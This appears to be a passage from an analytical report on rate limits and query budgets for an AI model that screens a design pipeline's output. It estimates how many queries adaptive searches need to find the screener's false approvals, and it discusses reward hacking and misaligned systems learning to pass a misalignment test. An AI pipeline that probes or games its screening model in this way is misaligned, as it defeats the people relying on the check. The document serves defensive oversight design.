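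The company has to estimate p by having reviewers check submissions. If they check N submissions and find no false approval, they can be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/N. Showing that p is below 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 submissions without a false approval, or 300 days of the pipeline's output. Reviewers can skip designs that the model rejected, but if it approves 81 of every 100, they still have to check 24,300. At ten minutes each, that is about 4,050 hours, more than two years of work for one person.

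The approval model also has to be much better than the standard requires. If p were exactly 0.01 percent, the reviewers would find three false approvals on average and would find none only one time in 20. For an even chance of finding none, p would have to be about 0.0023 percent. If the reviewers found one false approval, they would need about 47,000 submissions in total.

Combining the two formulas gives Q = r × N/3. At r = 1 percent, the company gets one query for every 300 submissions it audits, so an audit of 3,000 submissions supports a budget of ten, however good the model really is. The company would have to review 300 days of output to let one day's output through unreviewed, and it would be cheaper to review that day's designs as well. The calculation is more useful where mistakes are easy to undo and the company can accept a higher r. At r = 50 percent, the same audit would support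 500 queries.

Testing unacceptable designs separately takes less work than measuring p on ordinary submissions. If 10 percent of submissions are unacceptable and the model approves one in 1,000 of those, p is 0.01 percent. If the model rejected all of about 3,000 unacceptable designs, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it approves at most one in 1,000. Reviewing 1,000 ordinary submissions as well would establish the 10 percent figure to within about two percentage points.

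The 3,000 designs have to resemble the pipeline's own unacceptable designs, though. They can't come from past rejections, because a test on designs the model has already rejected would prove nothing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the same problem in *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans. FDA lets manufacturers add extra scans with abnormalities to a test, but warns that this may distort the results and says they should not choose scans by how the software performed on them. It suggests that a good study might report results both for a set enriched in this way and for consecutive cases from each site. The company could likewise test the model on unacceptable designs written by engineers and on a full week's submissions.

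### A search that learns from the answers

An audit measures p for the submissions the pipeline made during the audit. If the pipeline later starts revising its designs in response to the answers, p can be much higher. Competition organisers face the same problem. They limit resubmissions and round scores, which Blum and Hardt describe as "poorly understood heuristics".

The login standard's false match rate of one in 10,000 applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate the account holder. For people presenting a fake fingerprint or face, NIST recommends only that tests show an acceptance rate below 7 percent, up to 700 times as high. At 7 percent, ten independent attempts would have a 52 percent chance of at least one success. The cap of 100 attempts limits an impostor who isn't imitating anyone to a 1 percent chance, but it does little against someone with good fakes.

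For a search that learns, the company would have to measure success rates at different caps, as researchers have done for image classifiers, and choose the largest cap at which the best available attack succeeds at a rate of at most r. In the ResNet-50 tests described earlier, every cap would have been too high for an r of 1 percent, since DPAttack succeeded on 39.5 percent of photographs even with 20 queries.

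These measurements also take a lot of work. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, testers need to run about 300 searches from different unacceptable designs, and all of them have to fail. At a cap of 100 queries per search, that is up to 30,000 queries to the approval model, and the testers have to keep the answers away from the pipeline. The company would also need to repeat the tests as attacks improve.

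### How much time a rate limit buys

The table shows how long a search takes if each copy of the pipeline's design agent can submit 100 designs a day. The last column assumes that ten copies pool their answers. The examples come from the earlier sections and show only what searches of this size have achieved against other models.

| Queries | Example | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | DPAttack fools ResNet-50 on 92% of photographs | 5 days | half a day |
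| 3,000 | DPAttack fools a large CLIP model on 88.5% of photographs | 30 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | roughly enough to copy a decision tree with 318 endpoints | 1,000 days | 100 days |

A shared budget of 5,000 queries would stop only the search that needs 100,000, but it would do so permanently, however many copies took part. A rate limit would not stop any of the searches. It would give the company five days, a month or nearly three years to notice them, depending on the search, which helps only if someone is looking for them during that time.

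The delay from a rate limit helps if somebody reads the log every day and asks why the pipeline has submitted 60 versions of one synchroniser. It doesn't help much if reviewers only audit a few designs before release. If they check 5 percent of approved designs at random and a search produces one false approval on its fifth day, the audit has a 5 percent chance of catching it, the same as if the search had taken an hour.

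NIST sets both a rate limit and a total limit on failed fingerprint and face attempts. After five failures, or ten if the system checks for fakes, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with the check, the system turns off that method. The delay alone would allow 2,880 attempts a day. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an impostor who simply kept trying would have a 25 percent chance of getting in each day. The total limit keeps the chance at 1 percent or less.

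A rate limit can act as a budget if the company regularly replaces the approval model. With a limit of 100 queries a day and a new model every 90 days, nobody can send more than 9,000 queries to any one model. But this works only to the extent that the new model doesn't share the old one's errors.

### What honest users lose

On the typical day described earlier, the pipeline submits 90 acceptable designs and the model approves 80 of them. If the cap rules out revision, the company loses the other ten. Suppose instead that engineers may revise and resubmit every rejected design once, and that half of the acceptable ones then pass. The company recovers five good designs a day and uses 19 more queries, ten for acceptable designs and nine for unacceptable ones. If the model approves one in ten of those nine, false approvals rise from one a day to 1.9. Some revisions would fix a bad design, so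 the true increase is probably smaller, but even a single resubmission noticeably increases the risk.

Developers also lose information that they could use to improve their work. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) discusses scientific competitions, many of them in biomedicine, where organisers often limit submissions and round the scores. It calls this practice far from ideal because it also stops participants from refining their models.

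Chaibub Neto and colleagues found an attack on the Ladder, which was meant to make strict limits unnecessary. The attack works when the hidden dataset is small and submissions are unlimited. They simulated 1,000 measurements for 120 subjects and shuffled the outcomes, so no measurement could predict them. The attacker submits 1,000 models, each using one measurement, and notes which one last improved the score. In the next round, the attacker tries adding each remaining measurement to that one, and later rounds repeat the process. After ten rounds, the error on the public leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, but the expected error on other data was still close to 1, no better than always predicting the average.

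Ten rounds take almost 10,000 submissions, so a budget of 5,000 would have stopped the attack after five rounds. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a randomised version of the Ladder, which was more robust in their experiments. Better feedback rules can therefore reduce the need for a cap, but they don't remove it when the organiser has little data.

Making the model stricter can sometimes have fewer drawbacks than capping access to it. In Ray's test of existing maths checkers, a stricter one rejected the ten wrong outputs that the other checker accepted, and still accepted all 40 correct ones. But it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for the other checker, so it might reject correct answers in formats the test did not include.

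### Using the model for training

A cap conflicts most sharply with using the approval model as a training signal. For a sense of scale, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second stage of reinforcement learning for the language model of that name took 1,700 steps and used learned reward models only in the last 400. The team had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

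The first stage used 512 outputs per step, and the second kept most of its settings. If the second also used 512 outputs per step, the reward models scored at most 204,800 outputs (400 steps × 512). The real number was probably lower, because fixed rules scored the reasoning tasks in the same batches.

Even so, a single step would need more than five times the company's daily cap of 100 queries. A budget of 5,000 would last for fewer than ten steps, and at 100 queries a day the whole run would take 5.6 years. A cap low enough to limit a search for false approvals would therefore rule out this kind of training. Guo and colleagues did limit their use of the reward models, but to protect average quality, and their limit was about 40 times the budget in the running example.

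### One model for development, another for screening

The company can avoid this conflict by training two models, one for development and one for screening. The pipeline queries the development model without limit, for training and for comparing drafts, and submits only finished designs to the screening model. If one design in 20 reaches screening, the screening model receives five queries a day. A budget of 100 queries then lasts 20 days, and a budget of 5,000 lasts almost three years.

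*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research discussion site Alignment Forum, argues for holding a test back in this way. In its example, training produces an aligned AI, one with the goals its developers intended, only 10 percent of the time. The developers have a test that 90 percent of aligned systems pass and 90 percent of misaligned ones fail, but a small change is enough to make any misaligned system pass.

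If the developers train against the test, misaligned systems will probably just learn to pass it, so a system that passes is still aligned only about 10 percent of the time. If they instead save the test for the end, discard every system that fails and start again with another randomly chosen method, a system that passes is aligned with probability

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent

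A second held-back test of the same quality would raise this probability to 90 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. The post concedes that the benefit is small under less favorable starting assumptions. If 1 percent of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test may also produce more aligned systems in the first place. In odds form, the calculation is

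odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned systems / pass rate of misaligned systems)

Training on the test makes the last ratio worse, but it may improve the odds before the test. For example, if training raised the share of aligned systems from 10 to 40 percent and cut the ratio from 9 to 2, the chance that a passing system is aligned would rise from 50 to 57 percent. The reply also notes that retries can be very expensive when each requires a full training run. That matters less for a company that designs backup programs, since its pipeline can produce another design in minutes. With two models, the company can train on the development model, which may improve the designs, and keep the screening model out of training to protect the ratio.

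The reply's other objection is a reason for a cap even when the pipeline learns nothing from rejections. Retries are not independent, because a long run of failures suggests that none of the methods work. Suppose the company tests designs for a customer's request, using a test as accurate as the one in the post. There is an even chance that the request has an acceptable solution. If it does, 20 percent of the pipeline's designs are acceptable, and if it doesn't, none are. A design that passes on the first attempt then has a 50 percent chance of being acceptable. If the first ten designs fail and the eleventh passes, that chance is 19 percent. The company might therefore limit the number of attempts at each request and have a person review any request that reaches the limit without a pass.

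The arrangement depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the finished designs that reach the screening model are unacceptable. If the screening model approves one in ten of these, the chance of at least one false approval among 100 finished designs is 39 percent. If it shares so many errors with the development model that it approves half of the unacceptable designs, the chance is 92 percent.

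Building two models with different errors could be expensive. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used 66,000 pairs of responses to train a reward model for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled examples to train a safety model. The labels for the 66,000 pairs came from an earlier DeepSeek model, so a second helpfulness model trained on labels from that model would probably learn many of the same mistakes. The company would do better to start its screening model from a different language model and train it on verdicts from different reviewers.

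### How others protect a private test

Competition organisers already separate development from final testing. ARC Prize runs competitions based on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks. In 2025, it scored entries on a "semi-private" set of puzzles while the contest was open and announced scores on a fully private set once, after the contest closed (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) has the same rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, count 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team, so most teams presumably learned little from the live scores. Organisers can also tighten the limit during a contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), each team's limit fell from 50 submissions a day to 10 in the second phase.

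ARC Prize's policy for commercial AI models is that its tests are not a tool for iterative development. It runs each evaluation once and limits how many systems it tests, partly to keep the puzzles from leaking. It also compares scores on the public and semi-private puzzles, because a shrinking gap can mean that developers have begun to fit the semi-private ones. The company could similarly track the share of designs approved by the development model that the screening model also approves. If that share rises while audits find no improvement in the designs, the pipeline is probably adapting to the screening model.

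The most detailed rules come from FDA, which discourages manufacturers from reusing test scans at all. If they do, it recommends that they

- draw the scans at random from a collection that keeps growing
- set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each scan
- let only summary results reach the software's developers
- log every use of the data
- report results separately for reused and new scans, to show whether the software has become tuned to the old ones

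The company could give engineers a monthly approval rate from the screening model instead of individual verdicts. For 100 designs, the number of approvals carries less than 7 bits of information, compared with up to 100 bits for the individual verdicts. But engineers who can see which designs the company releases can work out most of the verdicts.

### When the budget runs out

Approving designs automatically once the queries run out would defeat the service's purpose. Stopping all work at that point is safe, but it lets one faulty agent halt the whole pipeline by using up everyone's queries. NIST has a similar concern about attackers who lock out an account's real owner. The company could set aside part of the budget for urgent work such as security fixes.

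Sending designs to human reviewers once the budget runs out avoids a complete stop. If the pipeline uses its 5,000 queries in the first 50 days of the year, 31,500 designs remain. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,250 hours and require about three full-time reviewers. With fewer reviewers, the company would face either a backlog or hasty approvals. Human review stops the pipeline from searching for the model's errors, but the pipeline can still learn about people from the reviewers' verdicts.

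Replacing the model and granting a new budget burdens users less, but it makes sense only if the new model doesn't repeat the old errors. Suppose a searcher knows 20 designs that the old model wrongly approved. If the new model has an independent one in ten chance of repeating each error, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. If the chance of repeating each error is one in 100, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one will pass. ARC Prize can publish new puzzles about once a year that are largely unrelated to the old ones, but a new approval model has to predict the same people's approval as before, often from much of the same data.

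Before it grants the new budget, the company can test whether the replacement model repeats old errors. It should keep every false approval its audits have found, train the replacement on some of them, and hold back the rest as a test. If the replacement rejects only the designs it trained on, it has memorised them, and a searcher could get a slightly changed design approved. If it also rejects the held-back designs, the training has probably removed a broader fault. However, the test can't include errors that only the searcher has found, and by the same 3/N rule, rejecting all of 30 held-back designs would show only that the model repeats fewer than about one in ten of the known errors.
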